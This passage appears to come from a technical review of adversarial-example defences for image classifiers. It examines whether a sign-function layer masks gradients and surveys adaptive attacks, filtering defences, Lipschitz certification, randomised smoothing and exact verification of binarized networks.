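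On CIFAR-10, the network with D was slightly more accurate under FGSM (89.30%) than on unaltered images (89.20%). If these figures cover all 10,000 test images, FGSM corrected ten more errors than it caused. An attack that follows a useful gradient should cause far more errors than it corrects. Even a robust network should lose some accuracy, because some images are always close to a class boundary.

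If D's derivative was zero throughout, FGSM would have returned the original images, and only attacks with a random start would have changed any pixels. The MNIST results fit this well. Accuracy was 97.11% without an attack and 97.12% under both FGSM and an iterated attack with an ℓ₂ limit. That is a difference of one image in 10,000, which could come from small numerical differences between runs. Only PGD, which usually has a random start, lowered accuracy noticeably, to 95.47%.

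A zero gradient can't by itself explain one result. On CIFAR-10, the same ℓ₂ attack lowered the defended network's accuracy by 1.54 percentage points, to 87.66%, while the undefended network lost 1.17 points. Some gradient may have reached the pixels in that experiment, or some other difference between the runs may have changed the result.

The CW results are the strongest evidence of masking. In its usual form, CW has no fixed limit on the perturbation. Shen and colleagues list it with ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.03, but it left their undefended CIFAR-10 network about 36% accurate both times, so it probably ignored ε. An unlimited attack that works properly should fool any classifier on nearly every image, since D can't remove a change that turns a car into a ship. The 36% suggests that CW was already performing poorly without D, perhaps because 100 steps were too few, but with D it had almost no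 effect, leaving accuracy at 89.03%.

Shen and colleagues mistakenly describe CW as an attack that doesn't use gradients, and take its failure as evidence that D also stops such attacks. Ding, Wang and Jin (2019), in *advertorch v0.1*, list CW among the gradient-based attacks in AdverTorch, the software toolbox that Shen and colleagues used. The first version of Shen and colleagues' paper includes a gradient-free attack, which changes a single pixel, but only against undefended networks. It would have been a weak test of D, because it lowered the undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

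PGD was also weaker than usual on CIFAR-10. With ε = 0.03 and 100 steps, it left the undefended ResNet-18 with 45.86% accuracy, while Gupta and Ajanthan's PGD reduced theirs to 0.00% in 20 steps at 8/255 (about 0.031). If Shen and colleagues applied ε after preprocessing, their limit was about a fifth as large, which could explain the difference. A badly chosen step size could also explain it. Shen and colleagues report neither the step size nor whether the attack started from a random point, although Ding and colleagues ask AdverTorch users to report both.

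PGD reduced undefended networks to below 1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.3 and on ImageNet at ε = 0.03. So its failure on the defended ImageNet network, which kept 63.72% accuracy, must be at least partly due to D. But we would expect the same failure whether D removes perturbations or hides the gradient. Running PGD at ε = 0.3 on the defended CIFAR-10 network would have been an easy check, but the first version gives results for that network only at ε = 0.03.

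The comparison with adversarial training doesn't help to decide, because the adversarially trained networks behaved strangely:

| Images | No attack | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 99.23% | 97.95% | 95.07% | 78.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | 86.13% | 71.51% | 69.43% | 1.85% |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.03 | 49.22% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.09% |

On CIFAR-10, the 69.43% accuracy under PGD is more than 20 points above the figures that Mądry, Athalye, Gupta and their colleagues obtained with a limit of about 0.03, which again suggests a smaller limit or a weaker attack. The 1.85% under CW would be normal for an attack without a limit, but such an attack should also have pushed the undefended network below 36%. If CW did stay within the limit, 1.85% is hard to reconcile with the robustness that others have measured.

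On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network was less accurate under FGSM than the undefended one, which had 5% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues note that adversarial training is difficult at ImageNet's scale, so the training may have failed. The adversarially trained network's accuracy is also almost exactly the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so the attacked images may have been corrupted. In either case, the network would not be a fair baseline for the claim that D outperforms adversarial training.

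### Whether the layers before D learned

Training uses the same backward pass as the attacks, so if D's derivative is zero, the gradient can't reach the weights of T either. The sign function meets the condition that Shen and colleagues set to keep training possible, but its derivative is zero wherever it exists, so T's weights still get no gradient.

Shen and colleagues describe training by ordinary gradient descent and don't mention a substitute gradient for D. If they used none, only f learned, and the layers before D kept their random initial weights. They don't report this; it is an inference from their description.

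A blocked gradient would explain why D works best right after the first convolution. There, only one layer stays random, and f can learn to use the signs of random filters. Moving D deeper leaves more layers untrained, so accuracy on unaltered images falls. If the attacks have no gradient either, accuracy under attack falls with it, as it does in the experiments on D's position. Shen and colleagues blame the loss of useful information, which may contribute. But Gupta and Ajanthan's binary ResNet-18 rounds its activations throughout and still reached 87.67%, so rounding deep inside a network need not be very harmful if the earlier layers can learn.

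The other possibility is that Shen and colleagues used a stand-in, such as the straight-through estimator, but did not describe it. T would then have learned normally. AdverTorch's attacks calculate gradients through the network's own code, so they would also have used the stand-in unless the researchers removed it before testing. The attacks would then effectively have been a form of BPDA, and the reported accuracy would be much better evidence for the defence. The odd ℓ₂ result on CIFAR-10 leaves this possibility open, but CW's almost complete failure counts against it.

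Both versions of the paper cite Athalye and colleagues, but neither reports an adaptive attack. There also appears to be no independent test of the defence, no journal or conference version of the paper, and no public code to confirm which gradient the attacks used. The published results therefore can't show whether the network removes perturbations or hides its gradients.

The missing experiment would take little work, because AdverTorch already included a BPDA wrapper in 2019 that lets a user replace D's backward pass in one line of code. If D removes the perturbations, accuracy on CIFAR-10 should stay near 89% under an attack that uses tanh as the stand-in, a stated limit in grey levels and enough steps. If accuracy falls to about the level of the undefended network under the same attack, D was only blocking the gradient.

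## How other rounding and filtering defences fared under stronger tests

Researchers have run similar experiments on other defences that round or filter an image or its features. When the defended network had been trained without adversarial training, nearly all of the reported robustness disappeared. The main exception is a filter for adversarially trained networks. It raised their accuracy under attack by about two percentage points, and at least part of that gain may be real.

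### Rounding the pixels

Thermometer encoding rounds the image before the first layer. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like the column of a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six thresholds, 0.1 to 0.6. A rise to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, but a rise to 0.72 turns the seventh digit into a one. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 56% of them are within 0.031 of a threshold, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to that amount can still switch many digits.

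The inventors knew that ordinary gradient attacks can't pass through this step, so they designed an attack for it. Under that attack, with ε = 0.031, an otherwise ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% using BPDA with a crude stand-in. For each digit, the stand-in has a slope of 1 if the pixel has passed the threshold and 0 if it hasn't. For a pixel at 0.69, the gradient therefore omits the seventh digit, the only one the attacker can switch. The attack still succeeded, so a stand-in evidently doesn't need to be very accurate.

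They also defeated two simpler ways of discarding detail, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which rounds each colour value to fewer levels. For both, the identity function was a good enough stand-in.

*Keep It Real* re-tested an earlier defence by the same researchers, which compresses each picture many times in a row. When they ran PGD through all 50 rounds of JPEG compression, with ε = 8/255, the classifier kept 67.92% accuracy on ImageNet. When they instead made the adversarial examples against a one-round version and tested them on the 50-round version, accuracy fell to 7.10%. A single round of JPEG kept 5.50%, so the other 49 rounds had mostly just made the gradient less useful to the attack.

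### Denoisers and learned compression

Filters that don't hide gradients can also fail. The High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser is a neural network that cleans an image before an ordinary classifier receives it, trained with the classifier's high-level features as a guide. The denoiser is differentiable and deterministic, so Athalye and Carlini could run unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. With ε = 4/255, the attack reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0%, and every targeted attack produced the chosen label.

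The denoiser's inventors tested it only against attackers who didn't know about it and so attacked the classifier alone. Athalye and Carlini point out that Carlini and Wagner defined this unaware attacker only to show that some defences fail even against such a weak attacker.

*Keep It Real* ran both kinds of test, among others, on learned compression, in which one neural network compresses the picture and another reconstructs it. The Hyperprior model is trained to reproduce the original as accurately as possible. The CRDR model can also fill in plausible detail that the compression has lost, such as the texture of leaves, which makes its pictures look more realistic. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 that classifies each model's reconstructions, with ε = 8/255.

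| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.73% | 61.72% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 27.16% | 57.36% |
| PGD through the defence, 10 steps | 78.72% | 23.92% |
| BPDA with the identity function | 3.18% | 50.77% |
| BPDA with a trained imitation of the defence | 0.02% | 26.64% |
| PGD through the defence, 400 steps (5,000 images) | 79.18% | 6.46% |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. Attacks through it did no damage, but attacks that ignored it did a lot. Its gradient was about as useful to the attack as noise. When the researchers replaced the gradient with random numbers, 400 steps of PGD left the accuracy at 78.74%, almost the same as with the real one.

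CRDR behaved differently, in that its own gradient was more useful to the attacker than either stand-in. The researchers conclude that its robustness comes from realism instead of masking. The last row weakens that conclusion, because accuracy on the same 5,000 images fell from 24.36% after 10 steps to 10.86% after 50 and 6.46% after 400, so most of the apparent robustness came from stopping the attack too early. Realism still seems to help somewhat. At ε = 4/255 and 400 steps, the high-realism version kept 19.22% accuracy and the low-realism version 7.68%. The high-realism version also kept a larger share of its original accuracy, 31% compared with 17%, so its advantage isn't only due to being more accurate on unaltered pictures. But the defence lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, as the same ResNet-50 is about 81% accurate without any compression.

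Some filters are so slow that testing them properly is barely practical. In *Keep It Real*, attacking a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model took two days on two A100 graphics processors for 64 images. The defence's accuracy under attack was about 20% at ε = 8/255, with the cleaning process shortened to make the attack feasible. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten times as long does not make a defence more robust. By that standard, a high score against a short attack on a slow filter is weak evidence of robustness.

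### Keeping only the largest activations

The k-winners-take-all activation function acts inside the network, as D does. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) uses it to replace the ReLU in every layer. The function keeps the k largest activations of the whole layer and sets the others to zero. If k is 2 and a layer outputs (3.0, 2.1, 2.0, 0.5), the next layer receives (3.0, 2.1, 0, 0).

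This removes a lot of information, but it does not remove small changes. Suppose an attacker lowers the second activation by 0.06 and raises the third by 0.06. The layer now outputs (3.0, 2.04, 2.06, 0.5), and the next layer receives (3.0, 0, 2.06, 0). The change has an ℓ₂ size of 0.085 in the layer's output and 2.94 in what the next layer receives, about 35 times as large.

Xiao and colleagues create these jumps deliberately to hide the gradient, aiming to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated". Between jumps a gradient exists, but it is accurate only in a tiny region around the image. They prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change to the input is very likely to alter which activations survive. They argue that training still works because jumps are much rarer when the weights change than when the image does.

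They also expected BPDA to fail, because they knew of no smooth function that resembles a whole k-winners-take-all network, and approximating each layer separately would let errors build up from layer to layer. In all their white-box tests, including PGD and CW, their networks were more robust than the same networks with ReLU.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, showed that an attacker doesn't need such a function. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), they used PGD with 400 steps and averaging to estimate the gradient better. The sign function shows why averaging can help. If we add random shifts between −0.1 and 0.1 to an activation and average the resulting signs, the average rises smoothly from −1 to 1 with a slope of 10. The attacker has to average the outputs and then measure the slope, because averaging the derivatives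 would still give zero. The same approach would work on D, even if the attacker couldn't think of a good stand-in.

k-winners-take-all was one of 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. Almost all of the 13 original papers had included an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence. Often the original researchers had reused an attack that had defeated some earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. Most were close to ordinary gradient descent, with a loss function chosen for the particular defence.

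No single attack would have defeated all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed set of attacks, such as AutoAttack. *Keep It Real* mentions a 2024 defence whose inventors claimed that it beat the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks. It turned out to be very vulnerable to adaptive attacks. However, the conclusion about automation dates from 2020, and the evidence for it concerns fixed procedures, so it doesn't rule out software that reads a defence's code and designs a new attack for it.

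### Filters on networks that are already robust

A network that is robust without its filter still has some protection when the filter fails, but this doesn't mean that the filter helps. The inventors of thermometer encoding combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept 47%. The combination did worse because the network had trained against the inventors' own attack, which was too weak to teach it to resist a stronger one. Adversarial examples from another network had already lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the white-box attack had, which is a warning sign of masking.

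Tramèr and colleagues also found that many of the defences they tested were less robust when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training was alone. Athalye and colleagues also tested PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one nearby. Its inventors had reported 46% accuracy with an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and BPDA reduced this to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not change its robustness.

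Poor training can't explain every such result. *Keep It Real* put CRDR in front of the 11 best ImageNet networks on RobustBench, without retraining them. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 4/255 fell for all 11, by 3.9 to 6.0 percentage points. The compression may discard detail that these networks learned to use.

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, report the opposite result with a filter inside the network. They take an adversarially trained network, freeze its weights and add the filter before every activation function. For each channel, they calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its activations over the training images. The filter sets any activation within ασ of μ to μ and leaves the others unchanged. They usually set α to about 0.2.

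For example, if μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and α = 0.2, every activation between 0.3 and 0.7 becomes 0.5. A perturbation that moves an activation from 0.45 to 0.60 has no effect on the next layer. One that moves it from 0.65 to 0.75 changes the filter's output from 0.5 to 0.75, so a change of 0.10 becomes 0.25. Like rounding, MeanSparse can enlarge changes as well as remove them. Amini and colleagues expect the trade-off to be worthwhile because activations near the mean are so common that they carry little information about the image.

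The table gives their main results. The first, last and CIFAR-100 rows use the ℓ∞ limits that are standard for those images.

| Images and limit | No attack, before | No attack, after | AutoAttack, before | AutoAttack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.68% | 93.63% | 73.71% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 95.54% | 95.49% | 84.97% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 75.22% | 75.17% | 42.67% | 44.78% |
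| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 78.92% | 78.86% | 59.56% | 62.12% |

These were record scores on RobustBench at the time. The original network accounted for more than 95% of each network's accuracy under attack, so these networks would still be robust even if the filter added nothing.

The filter's own contribution is less certain. Amini and colleagues add it only after training because, as they acknowledge, its derivative is zero inside the blocked band. But it blocks much less of the gradient than the sign function does. If a channel's activations are normally distributed, only 16% are within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean, and the gradient passes through the rest unchanged.

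They ran two tests on a smaller network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, to find out whether masking explains the gain. With α = 0.2, accuracy under the Square Attack rose from 57.37% to 60.30%. This attack uses no gradients, so the zero derivative can't account for the result, which is the best evidence that the filter removes some perturbations. But the Square Attack misses many errors. Auto-PGD, one of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, reduced the same network's accuracy to 50.37% with the filter and 49.12% without it.

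The other test was an adaptive attack that penalises changes to activations the filter would block, so that the perturbation goes into activations that pass through. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 53.89% under ordinary PGD to 53.56%, compared with 51.56% for the unfiltered network. However, this attack omits one of the most promising options, pushing a blocked activation out of the band so that the filter's output suddenly jumps. The penalty discourages such a push, and because the filter's derivative is zero inside the band, the gradient can't show whether it would help.

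BPDA with the identity function would supply the missing gradient. A transfer attack would be even easier because MeanSparse doesn't change the weights, which makes the unfiltered network an almost perfect surrogate for the filtered one. Amini and colleagues report neither test.

One of their ImageNet results suggests that AutoAttack may have overestimated the filtered network's robustness. Before they added the filter, AutoAttack was the stronger attack, as expected, leaving 59.56% accuracy compared with 61.42% for PGD with 50 steps. With the filter, PGD was stronger, leaving 61.78% compared with AutoAttack's 62.12%. The difference is small and may come from a copying error, because they give exactly the same 61.78% for a second network.

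*Keep It Real* includes an independent test of two MeanSparse networks, which were among the 11 from RobustBench. Under PGD at ε = 4/255, the vision transformer Swin-L had 65.12% accuracy with the filter and 61.94% without it. For ConvNeXt-L the figures were 61.98% and 60.48%, but at ε = 16/255 the filtered version was slightly worse than the original. These results support the claim that MeanSparse weakens ordinary attacks. But PGD used the same incomplete gradient here as in Amini and colleagues' own tests, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain is due to masking.

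The MeanSparse experiments also give a rough idea of how much a single filter can improve accuracy. Amini and colleagues tried one at each of the ResNet-18's 17 activation functions separately. With α = 0.2, the best position was the first, close to where Shen and colleagues put D. A filter there raised accuracy under Auto-PGD by 0.22 percentage points, compared with 1.25 points for all 17 together. The sign function discards far more than MeanSparse does, so D could have a larger effect. Still, the 43-point gain that Shen and colleagues report for D under PGD on CIFAR-10 is strikingly large by comparison.

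On an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, MeanSparse helped only against tiny perturbations. With α = 0.35, it raised accuracy from 49.09% to 56.36% at ε = 1/255, but only from 0% to 0.01% at ε = 8/255. The filter removes changes that are small when they reach it. In an ordinary network, a perturbation of 8/255 evidently produces changes too large for it to remove, while adversarial training may keep more of them small enough.

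### Low precision and adversarial patches

*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) reports that the rounding in low-precision networks protects them against small pixel changes, but much less against adversarial patches.

In their tests, a rounded network's accuracy under attack depended heavily on whether it had been trained with rounding. Under PGD with 20 steps and ε = 0.03, a full-precision network kept 3.21% accuracy, a network trained with rounding kept 52.64%, and one rounded after training kept only 8.32%. If rounding reliably removed perturbations, the network rounded after training should have benefited more. Training with rounding might make the weights better at keeping activations away from the thresholds, or it might only make the gradient less useful to the attack.

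Guesmi and colleagues themselves attribute the protection to distorted gradients. If they are right, many of the errors are probably still there. Gupta and Ajanthan's binary VGG-16 also looked robust under PGD, until a corrected attack reduced its accuracy to almost zero. The PGD in this experiment may have been weak for other reasons too. It lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained, full-precision network by less than four percentage points, whereas a 20-step attack with a similar limit lowered that of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by more than 40.

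For the patches, Guesmi and colleagues instead made each one on a 32-bit network and then tried it on networks with fewer bits, so the rounding could not interfere with the gradient. On ImageNet, patches that covered 6% to 10% of the picture fooled the 32-bit networks 96% to 100% of the time and the 2-bit networks 50% to 66% of the time. Rounding to 2 bits prevented between a third and a half of the successes, although the paper describes this as no significant weakening.

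Patches get through because they change pixels by much more than rounding can remove. In the earlier example, where a filter had 27 weights of 0.1 or −0.1, a perturbation of 0.03 per pixel could move the activation by at most 0.081. A patch can change each pixel by up to 1, so it can move the same activation by up to 2.7, far enough to cross several thresholds. A defence that removes only small changes therefore offers little protection against patches, even if it works as intended.

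The comparison between the two kinds of attack is still not quite fair, because the pixel attacks had to follow the rounded network's gradient and the patches did not. Also making the small pixel perturbations on the 32-bit network, then transferring them to the rounded one, would show how much of the difference comes from the size of the change and how much from the gradient. Guesmi and colleagues also propose a defence that trains the network on patches at several levels of precision and cuts the patches' success rate by up to 25%. It also adds random disturbances to the gradients to disrupt an attacker's search, so it needs testing with attacks that don't depend on those gradients.

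## Limits on propagation that can be proved

A defence that has survived many attacks may still fail against a better one. A proof can rule this out for a given image and a given limit on the perturbation. Researchers have made such proofs practical for two kinds of network. In one, no layer increases the distance between two inputs, so a perturbation can't grow before it reaches the class scores. In the other, every hidden unit has only two possible outputs, and a program can work out whether any perturbation within the limit changes the label.

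### From a margin to a safe radius

The Lipschitz constant L of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. In a network of weight matrices and ReLUs, L is therefore at most 1 if no matrix has a singular value above 1.

Anyone who knows L can calculate a guarantee from a single forward pass. A perturbation δ moves the list of logits by at most L‖δ‖. The gap between two logits closes fastest if the higher one falls and the lower one rises by the same amount a. The gap then shrinks by 2a, while the list of logits moves by √(a² + a²) = √2 · a. If the top logit leads all others by a margin m, the label therefore can't change as long as

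‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2 · L).

For m = 0.5 and L = 1, this radius is 0.354. Researchers often test with a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, for which a margin of 0.2 is enough.

A wide margin guarantees little if L is large or unknown. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but moving the image by only about 0.07 changed its answer. A network with L = 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24.

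The product of the layers' constants can also greatly overstate L. If one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂, the product is 4, but L is 1 because the two layers together leave the input unchanged. For an ordinary deep network, the product is usually so large that the guaranteed radius is close to zero.

### Layers that preserve lengths

The usual solution is to make the weight matrices orthogonal, which means that all their singular values are 1. A rotation, for example, might turn (3, 4) into (5, 0), which has the same length. Dividing an ordinary matrix by its largest singular value also lowers its Lipschitz constant to 1, but the matrix then shrinks vectors in directions with smaller singular values. Over many layers, this can erase the differences that separate the classes.

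A training penalty like the one Lin and colleagues used pulls the singular values towards 1 but doesn't guarantee they reach it. Other designs calculate the weights from free parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for example, training can adjust an angle, and the layer uses the rotation matrix for that angle.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update the orthogonal matrices directly by multiplying them by small rotations. They approximate these rotations to save time, so after each pass through the training data they reset every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. They also replace convolutions with shifts, which move some of the activations by one position. They prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed.

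An orthogonal layer preserves a perturbation's length, so it doesn't block it. The prediction is safe because the perturbation doesn't grow and the margin is wide enough. Shen and colleagues' D is supposed to remove the perturbation, but it uses the sign function, which has no Lipschitz constant, so this theorem can't certify a network that contains D.

Wide margins require a training loss that penalises any margin below √2 · L · ε, and this lowers ordinary accuracy. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme* (2025, title shortened) trained one CIFAR-10 network mainly for accuracy. It classified 85% of images correctly but had certificates for none of them at the test radius. Another network, trained for robustness, was 71% accurate and had certificates for 47% of images.

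### Certified and measured accuracy

Certified accuracy, a lower bound on robust accuracy, is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least ε. Hu and colleagues report the highest certified accuracies yet for Lipschitz networks. The table lists them beside AutoAttack's results for two adversarially trained networks to which Amini and colleagues later added their filter. The third column converts each limit into the largest ℓ₂ change it allows, assuming ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels.

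| Network | Limit | Largest ℓ₂ change | No attack | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | ℓ₂, 36/255 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7%, proved |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | ℓ₂, 108/255 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8%, proved |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1.74 | 93.68% | 73.71%, measured |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | ℓ₂, 36/255 | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2%, proved |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for a larger radius | ℓ₂, 1 | 1.00 | 41.0% | 22.4%, proved |
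| ImageNet, adversarial training | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 6.09 | 78.92% | 59.56%, measured |

LipNeXt's 81.7% does not make it more robust than the network with 73.71%, because LipNeXt's figure covers only much smaller perturbations. An ℓ₂ limit of 36/255 is so small that changing 1,296 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers by one grey level each uses all of it. The adversarially trained networks faced perturbations up to 12 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 43 times as long on ImageNet. However, a better attack could lower those networks' figures, whereas it can't lower LipNeXt's if the proofs are sound.

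More training images help both kinds of network. Adding images from a diffusion model to the training set raised a LipNeXt network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2%, with no change in the network's size. Brau and colleagues put the best measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for a network trained on 300 million generated images using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They cite an estimate that reaching a plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

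Larger networks also help. On ImageNet, LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, beats the previous best design, BRONet, with 86 million, by 3.6 percentage points at 36/255 when neither uses generated images. The benefit of size may be smaller than this gap suggests, because BRONet, which *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduced, reaches 40.7% with generated images, half a point below LipNeXt.

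Vision transformers are harder to certify than convolutional networks because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another and so have no Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with comparable certificates.

Certificates can also be wrong. One common method approaches a matrix's largest singular value from below, so if it stops early, it underestimates L and exaggerates the radius. If the true L is 1.2 and the program uses 1, a margin of 0.5 appears to guarantee a radius of 0.354 instead of 0.295. Brau and colleagues describe published code whose flaws led it to certify 98.42% of MNIST images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on more images than the code had left uncertified. They also warn that because LipNeXt trains in low precision, the validity of its constant depends on the arithmetic used throughout.

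### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can give guarantees even for a network that contains D. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, lets the network classify each copy, and takes the most common answer. Moving the image slightly changes the average vote only gradually, even if the network's individual answers jump. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top two classes get shares p_A and p_B of the votes, the guaranteed ℓ₂ radius is

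(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32.

The shares are estimated from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. It also applies to the vote, not to a single pass through f(D(T(x))), so a good result would not show that D itself removes perturbations. Smoothing the same network without D would be more informative, because it would show whether the radius shrinks.

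### Checking every state of a sign network

In a network whose hidden units all use the sign function, with weights of −1, 0 or 1, each hidden unit outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, after inverting those with negative weights. Checking whether any image within ε of the original gets a different label then becomes a problem in Boolean logic.

A program called a SAT solver can solve such puzzles. It guesses a value and works out what follows. For example, suppose a unit outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs are 1. If the solver has set the output to 0 and one input to 1, the other two inputs must be 0. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it records which guesses caused it, so it doesn't repeat them, and goes back. The search ends with either a misclassified image or a proof that none exists.

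*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents a solver that handles these counting rules directly. The larger network in the paper has four convolutional layers, with 32, 32, 64 and 64 channels, and three fully connected layers, with 512, 512 and 10 units. Most of its weights are zero. Jia and Rinard trained a separate version for each ℓ∞ limit and checked every test image, which took less than 0.2 seconds per image on average.

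| Images and limit | No attack | PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.46% | 95.47% | 91.68% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.36% | 87.90% | 77.59% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.35% | 38.22% | 30.49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.00% | 26.41% | 22.55% |

PGD missed errors on 4% to 10% of all test images, even though it used a smooth stand-in for the sign function's derivative. The size of this gap depends heavily on the stand-in. Jia and Rinard trained and attacked a CIFAR-10 network using one with a slope of 1 between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere. Accuracy under PGD was 22.79%, but the exact figure was 11.13%, so about half of the apparent robustness was false. With a tanh stand-in, whose steepness they adjusted during training to make PGD as strong as possible, the figures were 24.69% and 20.08%. Even a BPDA attack that uses tanh could therefore overestimate D's robustness.

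To speed up the proofs, Jia and Rinard added a training penalty that lowers the counting thresholds, which makes the puzzles easier to solve. The strongest version of the penalty cut the average solving time on 40 CIFAR-10 images from 206 seconds to 0.009 seconds, but accuracy on unaltered test images fell from 53.91% to 35.17%.

The sign function did not make these networks unusually robust, either. For a smaller design and perturbations of up to 2/255, the exact method proved 26.13% of CIFAR-10 images robust with sign units, while an earlier study proved 45.93% robust with ReLU units. The advantage of sign units was faster verification, since the ReLU proofs took about a minute per image.

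No known method quickly verifies every sign network. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that even deciding whether some input produces a chosen output is NP-hard. The proof turns arbitrary logic puzzles into sign networks. For example, a unit that computes sign(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2) from inputs of ±1 outputs −1 only if all three are −1, so it represents "x₁ or x₂ or x₃". Another unit can check that all such statements hold. A method that quickly verified every sign network would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

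Newer tools are faster or more trustworthy. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) make their solver write out each proof so that a separate, formally verified program can check it. The solver settled all 125 robust cases in their benchmark, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs. The checks also exposed a bug in the solver that ordinary testing had missed. But these networks take black-and-white images, and the proofs cover only attacks that flip a limited number of pixels.

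*Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) allows continuous pixel values and covers both ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ limits on the perturbation. It calculates bounds instead of searching every case, so for some images it may not determine whether the network is robust.

### A sign layer inside an ordinary network

Shen and colleagues' network has one sign layer between ordinary layers, so a pure logic solver can't represent it. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended a verifier for ReLU networks to handle such mixtures. The extended verifier splits each undecided sign unit into two cases, one for each output, and splits ReLU units similarly. Once it has fixed every unit's case, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which are easy to solve.

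To test D, the program would first calculate how far the permitted images can move each activation after the first convolution. Only activations that can change sign need a split, which is about 8,000 of 65,536 for CIFAR-10 by the earlier rough estimate. Many combinations of signs are impossible because the filters share pixels, but the program has to prove that they are. Each undecided ReLU in f then adds two more cases.

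Amir and colleagues tested a far smaller network on 28 by 28 pixel pictures of clothing. It had two convolutional layers, with three and two filters, and was 70.97% accurate. The program had two hours and eight processor cores for each of 300 questions, and it settled 203. It proved the network robust in 138 cases, taking nine seconds on average, and found adversarial examples in the other 65, taking 22 minutes on average. Shen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 64 filters in its first layer alone, so this program has little chance of verifying it. Verifying a miniature version with D after its first convolution might be feasible. Comparing that version's exact robust accuracy with that of the same network without D would test the blocking claim directly.

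Ordinary layers also reintroduce rounding errors, which a network made only of sign units can mostly avoid because it works almost entirely with whole numbers. Verifiers for ordinary networks usually ignore these small errors. Jia and Rinard note that attackers can exploit them to construct adversarial examples for networks that such a verifier has declared robust.

Another option is to keep D but build f from layers that don't stretch distances, so that L = 1 for f. If at most n signs can flip, D's output moves by at most 2√n, and the label is safe if 2√n < m/√2, or n < m²/8. For 8,000 flips, the margin m has to exceed 253, which is barely possible. Two images from different classes that differ in half of their 65,536 signs are 362 apart after D, so their margins can average at most 256. A useful certificate of this kind would therefore need training that keeps far more activations away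 from zero, or a tighter bound on how many signs can flip together.

### Certificates in feature and perceptual distance

All the accuracy figures above are for limits on pixel changes. The style attack moved CIFAR-10 images by an ℓ₂ distance of about 4, nearly 30 times the usual certified radius of 0.141, so a certificate at that radius does not cover the attacked images.

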